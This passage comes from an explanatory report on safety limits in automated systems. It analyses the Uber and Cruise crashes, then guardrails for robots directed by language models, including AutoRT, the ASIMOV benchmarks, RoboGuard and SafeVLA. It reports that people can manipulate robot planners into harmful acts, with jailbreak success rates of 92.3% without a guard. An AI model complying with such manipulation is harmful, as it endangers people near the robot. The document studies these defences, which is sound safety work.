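| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round; a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The block ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
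| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no direction of travel, although she was walking across the road. The software also based its predictions on the type of object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

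### One second without braking

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the car's rule for emergencies:

1. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second.
2. For one second, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator that this had begun. Uber called this step *action suppression*.
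3. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked.
4. If not, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

Uber told the NTSB it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a reasonable concern. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not say how many of these crashes followed needless braking.

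However, waiting a second makes a real emergency much worse. A car travelling at 43 mph, 26 metres from a stationary obstacle, needs to brake at about 7.2 metres per second squared to stop before hitting it, which is just above the limit. After a second without braking, it is less than 7 metres away and needs to brake at about 28, which no ordinary car can do. Unless the obstacle moved or the operator acted, the third step would hardly ever apply. The car would therefore brake hard when it could just avoid a collision, but do very little when the situation was slightly more urgent. The F-16's ground-avoidance system also ranks non-interference above protection, but it waits only while the aircraft still has room to recover.

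Besides the pause, a limit on how quickly braking could build up also weakened the braking in Tempe. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking at the full permitted rate from that instant would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But under the limit, the car needed more than a second to reach the full rate, so even without the pause it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. When the pause began, the software had already lost most of the time in which gentler braking would have worked.

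### Brakes and people that Uber had taken away

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

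Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and the same model of car, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

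The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of this operator before the crash.

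Each layer had therefore become weaker on the assumption that another would work. Uber restricted its software's emergency braking because the operator was supposed to intervene, and disabled Volvo's without fully replacing it. It also removed the second person, who might have noticed the hazard or the operator using her phone. The operator behaved as if the car could drive safely without her attention. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

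Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit. It had shortened the pause in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact and build up braking force four times as quickly. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, moved its own radars to another frequency, and added a rule for deciding which system had priority. It also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

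Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the pause was unnecessary, at least at speeds up to 25 mph. The company had also changed much of the other software, so this is weak evidence about whether the old system needed the pause at 45 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough that there would have been no emergency for the braking rule to handle.

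### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and parts of the appendix are blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the timelines from the two documents and advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

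On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody aboard and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The times below are relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit her:

- *2.9 seconds before:* The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph and does not slow down.
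- *0.78 seconds before:* She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres in front of the car.
- *0.25 seconds before:* The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer.
- *Impact:* The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front left wheel runs over her.
- *1.78 seconds after:* The car comes to a stop.
- *1.83 seconds after:* It sets off again with the woman underneath. It drags her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.
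- *8.8 seconds after:* It stops for good.

She survived with serious injuries. Exponent calculates that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she landed, and doubts that a reasonable human driver could have avoided her. But the Nissan had hit her more than 2 seconds earlier, in view of the Cruise car's cameras. Exponent estimates that the car needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a standstill, so it could have stopped if it had braked immediately after that first collision. Its software accounted for where the woman and the Nissan were each heading, but not for the possibility that they would collide. Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane is dangerous because nobody can predict where the person will end up.

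### Why pulling over was the wrong fallback

Cruise's software estimated how serious a collision was, partly from the type of object the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact counted as less serious and led to an *outermost lane stop*, in which the car moves out of traffic before it parks.

The software chose the second response because it had misjudged where the woman was. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, as the rule required, but a second error set it moving. Its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software looked for a place to stop further on.

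The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped state. Moving aside usually reduces risk, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a crash or delay an ambulance. Cruise's cars had often blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. But pulling over is a poor choice when someone may be under the car. Suppose waiting in the lane for help carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious injury, and moving will seriously injure anyone underneath. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is much higher than that when a car has just hit what may be a person and can no longer locate them.

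Cruise's remote staff could have helped. They connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move at all until the position of everyone nearby is clear.

A monitor for mechanical faults eventually stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and began to stop the car. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them as a person's. The wheel monitor, which also could not recognise a person, helped because its measurement did not depend on the software's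 incorrect estimate of her position.

### What was learned and what was fixed

Neither investigation gives evidence that a learned policy overrode its constraints to increase its reward. Uber's planner adjusted speed and steering to follow a mapped route smoothly and avoid obstacles. The NTSB does not describe a reward or say that the planner had learned by trial and error. Engineers chose the limits on braking, the one-second pause and the rule against braking only to soften an impact.

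Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. Before the crash, the car accelerated while the woman was still crossing its lane because the model predicted that she would be out of the way. She did leave the lane in time, but the extra speed left the car less room to react to anything unexpected. The public version of Exponent's report does not include the planner's objective. It attributes the dragging to the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact and to the wrong map label, both of which were inputs to a fixed rule.

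In both cars, the hard limits and fallbacks did what their designers specified. A reward penalty might have allowed the same mistakes, but replacing it with a fixed rule does not help if the rule is wrong for the situation or is applied to false information.

### When another layer makes a car safer

Adding more layers, a common lesson from crashes like these, helps much less if whatever defeats the first layer can also defeat the second, as the example of two detectors on Digit showed. When one cause defeats both layers, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

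Cruise's car used the same faulty estimate of the woman's position to judge how serious the collision was and whether it was safe to move. A second rule that used that estimate would probably have approved the manoeuvre too. In Tempe, Uber's emergency rule could not start until the software had placed the woman in the car's path, so every earlier error in tracking her affected the rule as well. Volvo's braking system used its own detection and might well have responded sooner. But without changes, Volvo's radar and Uber's could have interfered with each other, and a badly integrated layer can make the existing ones less reliable.

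A human backup is not independent either. If an operator looks away 34% of the time, she can reduce crashes from software mistakes by a factor of three at most, even if she reacts perfectly while watching. The NTSB also cites research showing that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. If an improvement halves the software's mistakes but doubles the share that the operator misses, the number of crashes stays the same.

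The handover in Uber's car was also too short. According to research that Exponent cites, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to an expected hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. An operator who first noticed the danger when Uber's one-second pause began would usually still have been reacting when it ended.

Real emergencies are so rare that even occasional false alarms can outnumber them. If a car meets a real emergency every 100,000 miles but falsely detects one every 1,000, about 99% of its emergency stops will be needless. Engineers can let either of two detectors trigger the brakes, which catches more real hazards but adds the false alarms of both. Or they can require both to detect a hazard before the car brakes, which removes many false alarms but misses any hazard that either detector misses. Uber's car worked the second way in the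 most urgent cases, since it would not brake hard unless the operator also recognised the danger. Volvo's system would have worked the first way. Adding layers can therefore make a car less safe if every layer has to detect the danger before the car acts.

### Recalls and new rules

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise says the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved off and dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. The law firm found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. It found no evidence of an intent to mislead, though it did not interview the regulators. Regulators can't act as an outer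 layer of protection if a company doesn't point out the most serious fact about a crash.

In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, their collision-detection system might wrongly make the car try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated the software in its supervised test cars and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service, according to *NHTSA Recall #23E086000*.

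After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment. These assessments were voluntary at the time. The NTSB also asked Arizona to review companies' plans for managing crashes and inattentive operators before allowing tests.

On 28 April 2026, California adopted its own stricter rules, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars. It must also prepare a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The mileage alone would be unlikely to expose a rule like Cruise's, because Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles, a hundred times the distance required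 at each stage, before one first injured a pedestrian in the San Francisco crash.

Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These figures could show how often cars brake needlessly, which outsiders have rarely been able to see. But a company that wants to report little hard braking has the same incentive that led Uber to limit its cars' braking, so regulators will need to read the figures alongside the collision reports.

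Other provisions require remote staff to have training and suitable licences, and companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can order cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct the cars to leave within two minutes. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Since that date, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

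The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather without suspending its whole permit. The DMV's summary includes no rule on whether a car may move after hitting someone, so each company seems to decide this in its own safety case.

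## Robots directed by language models: limits on meaning as well as motion

A robot can start a fire by laying a towel over a hot heater without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance from people. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may receive almost any request, so it also needs limits on what its actions mean. Google DeepMind calls this *semantic safety*. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as the countless common-sense constraints that apply around people, many of which rarely come up.

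### From an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* takes in the same things but produces numbers that move a robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, uses one of each. Suppose someone tells such a robot to clear the sofa:

1. The vision-language model, which acts as the planner, breaks the request into steps, such as picking up the towel and putting it somewhere else.
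2. It passes the steps to the action model one at a time.
3. The action model turns each step and the latest camera images into movement commands.
4. Controllers built for that particular robot carry out the commands and enforce limits on force and collisions.
5. The planner checks the video to see whether the step has worked, then repeats it or moves on.

If the planner picks the heater as the place for the towel, the towel will end up there even if every layer below works perfectly. The barrier conditions that protected the Kinova arm cannot prevent this, because a plan in words has no measurable distance from a boundary.

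Developers can also connect the planner to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the planner fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Boston Dynamics' Spot.

### AutoRT: written rules, people and a switch

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe an early system of this kind, which Google DeepMind used to collect training data. One-armed robots on wheels drove around offices, kitchens and cafeterias, and a language model proposed tasks based on what their cameras saw. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak. Several layers limited what they did:

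- *Written rules.* The prompt included a "robot constitution". It told the model not to injure people, not to attempt tasks involving people or animals, not to handle sharp or electrical objects, and not to lift anything heavier than a book.
- *A task filter.* A second prompt repeated the rules and asked a language model to accept or reject each proposed task.
- *A force limit.* A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold.
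- *A supervisor.* Unless barriers enclosed the workspace, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. Each person usually supervised three to five.
- *A physical switch.* Pressing a stop button disengaged a robot immediately.

Some of the rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Ahn and colleagues dropped the rule against allowing harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for tasks that would damage the robot.

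In 64 ordinary scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks under these rules, and the researchers judged 228 of them (88%) acceptable, meaning safe and feasible. The filter passed 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable. It caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and wrongly rejected 28 acceptable ones. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed were all meant for remote human operators, who refused them.

The researchers also set up five harder scenes containing people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals, and removed the rules from one or both prompts. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were acceptable:

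| | Proposed without the rules | Proposed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Filter without the rules | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Filter with the rules | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules helped a great deal, but even when both prompts included them, one in six of the tasks that passed was unacceptable. The filter caught 35 of 41 bad tasks when the first prompt, which generated the proposals, left out the rules, but only 10 of 15 when it included them. The bad tasks that remain after a first prompt with the rules are probably hard for language models to recognise, so a second prompt with the same rules tends to miss them too. Cruise's car had a similar weakness because two of its decisions relied on the same wrong estimate.

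The 77,000 attempts are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A simple scripted pick-up routine made 95% of them. The learned action model made only 936 and succeeded in fewer than 5% of those, so the trial provides little evidence about the safety of a much more capable robot. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, and that some human supervision remains necessary.

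### What Google DeepMind says about its newest models

In Gemini Robotics 2, the planner does part of the supervisor's job. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that the planner detects nearby people better than earlier versions did and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. They do not say how often it fails to stop.

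Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the company does not offer it as a substitute for certified equipment. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. For an action model that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends a reasoning model above it to handle meaning and safety-critical controllers below it to handle collisions and force.

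Timing is one reason to keep those lower controllers. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely the planner could identify when an event happened in a video, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. If it detected a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second that late, the person would already be 1.5 metres closer. Thumm and Althoff's shield for an industrial arm, by contrast, repeats its check every 4 milliseconds.

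### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind measures how well models understand physical danger with a set of tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with methods for writing and amending robot constitutions automatically. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, released a second version with three parts:

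- *Injury* has 319 written scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likeliest injury, judge its severity and predict the effect of a proposed action.
- *Video* has 287 generated clips, about a third of which show a realistic injury. The model has to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it.
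- *Constraints* has 164 images, each paired with a limit for a particular robot. For example, one robot can carry 10 kg per arm, has to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift more. The model has to point to the objects it may handle, and pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation.

Three leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, were good at recognising danger described in text, naming the right type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect safety, where the top score was 74%, and at judging how severe the injury would be afterwards, where it was 66%. Two of the three were also much worse at recognising risks in video than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the clips.

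The models did worst on the limits of particular robots, with violation rates between 38.6% and 75%. All three leading models chose to grip an object at an unsafe point, where it would have swung out of a simple clamp. Smaller, faster models that a robot can run on board generally scored lower than large ones. Giving any of the models more time to reason helped.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 extra examples that taught it to list every object in the image, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. Next, they used reinforcement learning that deducted reward for pointing to a forbidden object. The resulting model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models. This was a large gain from very little data, but the limit was still enforced only by a penalty during training.

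The models in these tests are more than a year old, and Hansen and Xu report that the newest planner follows safety instructions significantly better than its predecessor. But even if a model made no mistakes on the 164 images, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that its violation rate on similar images was below about 1.8%. A robot that made 100 such choices a day could still make nearly two mistakes a day. The researchers also dropped scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, and a robot in a home can't avoid those.

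A newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers the planner's decisions during a task. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* (2026) objects that passing such a test does not certify a whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. The objection is sound because a robot that inspects building sites has to enter areas that an office robot should avoid.

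### RoboGuard: turning a rule into a formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a separate guard whose rules a designer can change for each site. People can talk robots directed by language models into unsafe acts, so the guard has its own language model, which never receives the user's words. This model receives the designer's rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the places, objects and people the robot has found. From these it writes constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with symbols for terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against these constraints.

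Suppose the designer's rule is "do not create a fire hazard", and the map shows a towel, a laundry basket and a heater that is on. (This example is invented. The robot in the experiments could drive and inspect things but had no arm.)

1. The guard's language model works out that the towel could catch fire and writes G(!place(towel, heater)). G means "always" and ! means "not", so the robot must never place the towel on the heater.
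2. The software converts the formula into a simple machine with two states, *allowed* and *violated*. It starts in *allowed*, and the action place(towel, heater) moves it to *violated* for good.
3. The planner proposes pick(towel), then place(towel, heater). The first action leaves the machine in *allowed*, but the second moves it to *violated*.
4. The guard rejects the plan. If the planner had chosen the basket, the machine would have stayed in *allowed* and the plan would have gone ahead unchanged.

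Formulas can also control the order of actions. If the towel is already on a cold heater, the formula !turn_on(heater) U remove(towel), where U means "until", keeps the heater off until the robot has removed the towel.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that the guard follows the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, but their printed algorithm either passes the whole plan or falls back on the safety constraints alone. This makes it more like a Simplex switch than a safety filter. After a fallback, the user's task may go undone unless the planner proposes a different plan.

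The guard's output provably satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes, but the proof does not cover whether the formulas express what the designer meant.

### RoboGuard's tests, costs and failures

In the main tests, the guard had three rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. Each method was tested on 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials. The planner alone refused nearly all the requests when they were put plainly, but the most effective form of manipulation got it to comply 92.3% of the time. The guard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see everything inside the guard. With the guard in place, the robot could still do all of the harmless tasks.

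On a real wheeled robot, the guard blocked all 35 manipulated requests and allowed all ten harmless tasks. With only 35 trials, the guard could still fail to block up to about 8% of manipulated requests. The researchers also think the real surroundings were easier than the hardest simulated ones.

The check itself is exact, so the failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In some trials, for instance, the guard had to classify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, 4.3% of the manipulated requests succeeded when the language model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas, and 12.8% succeeded when it didn't. The figure rose to 25.7% when the model skipped this reasoning and its output was also made more random.

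Each check takes one call to a language model and about 4,300 *tokens*, the word fragments that the models process. This is practical for checking a plan, but almost certainly too slow for checking individual movements. The guard also depends on the robot's map. In one trial, it let the robot explore freely until the robot detected a person, then generated a constraint to keep the robot away from them. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would make the guard fail, and that temporal logic may not suit dangers that depend on how the robot moves.

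*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that guards of this kind stop explicit hazards by aborting the task but struggle when the instruction is harmless and the danger arises during the work. Such dangers can be common. *SafeRelBench* (2026) tested seven agents directed by vision-language models on household tasks, using 507 samples in all, and found that they completed tasks substantially more often than they completed them safely. The agents often chose a sensible action too early because they had overlooked the relations between objects. A formula like the one for the cold heater can prevent this, but only if the guard's language model recognises the danger and writes the formula.

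### SafeVLA: training the action model under a cost limit

RoboGuard needs a plan made of named actions, but an action model outputs only numbers. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train the action model to be safer. They define the safety requirements, deliberately provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, and then use reinforcement learning to improve task performance while limiting the average safety cost. This training problem is the constrained Markov decision process from the first section. PaperNotes' summary of the work, also titled *SafeVLA*, reports that the method reduced the cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85% on tasks that involve both moving around and handling objects.

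Large safety gains evidently don't have to reduce performance, at least on those tasks. But about a sixth of the violation cost remained, and the limit still applies only to an average. *VLSA* (2025) points out that this kind of training provides no way to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. It proposes a layer that adds explicit constraints during operation, without retraining. Such a layer could stop the arm from hitting the heater, but another part of the system would have to recognise that a towel should not be put on it.

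*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate the safe set from camera images, using the same reachability theory as the quadrotors that learned in flight. During training, the policy maximises reward well inside the estimated set and learns to recover near its edge. Across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, the method cut the total safety cost by 57% on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. However, a vision-language model supplies the safety scores that the network learns from. If that model scores a towel on a heater as safe, the estimated safe set will probably include that situation.

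### Whether a written rule is a hard constraint

A rule in a prompt is not a hard constraint, because nothing forces the model to prioritise it over the rest of the prompt. In AutoRT's hardest scenes, five unacceptable tasks got through even though both prompts contained the rules.

RoboGuard's formulas are hard constraints on a robot's plan. Once the guard has written G(!place(towel, heater)), it rejects any plan containing that action, however useful the plan would be. The towel could still end up on the heater if the map labels the heater as a shelf or the language model does not connect towels with fire, because the guard would then have no formula to enforce.

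Every hard limit, including the cart's braking rule, depends on information that may be wrong. Engineers can measure a distance sensor's error and stop the cart a few centimetres earlier to allow for it, but a phrase like "fire hazard" has no obvious equivalent. A designer can tell the model to reject anything doubtful, but AutoRT's filter already rejected 12% of the acceptable tasks in ordinary scenes. An error rate measured in offices also may not apply to a kitchen, where the objects are different.

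For the worst dangers, designers can use limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. AutoRT's staff removed unsafe objects from the rooms as well as telling the model not to touch them. In a home, an installer could mark a zone around the heater that the arm may not enter, which would work even if the robot couldn't recognise a heater. But the robot then couldn't remove a towel that somebody had left there.
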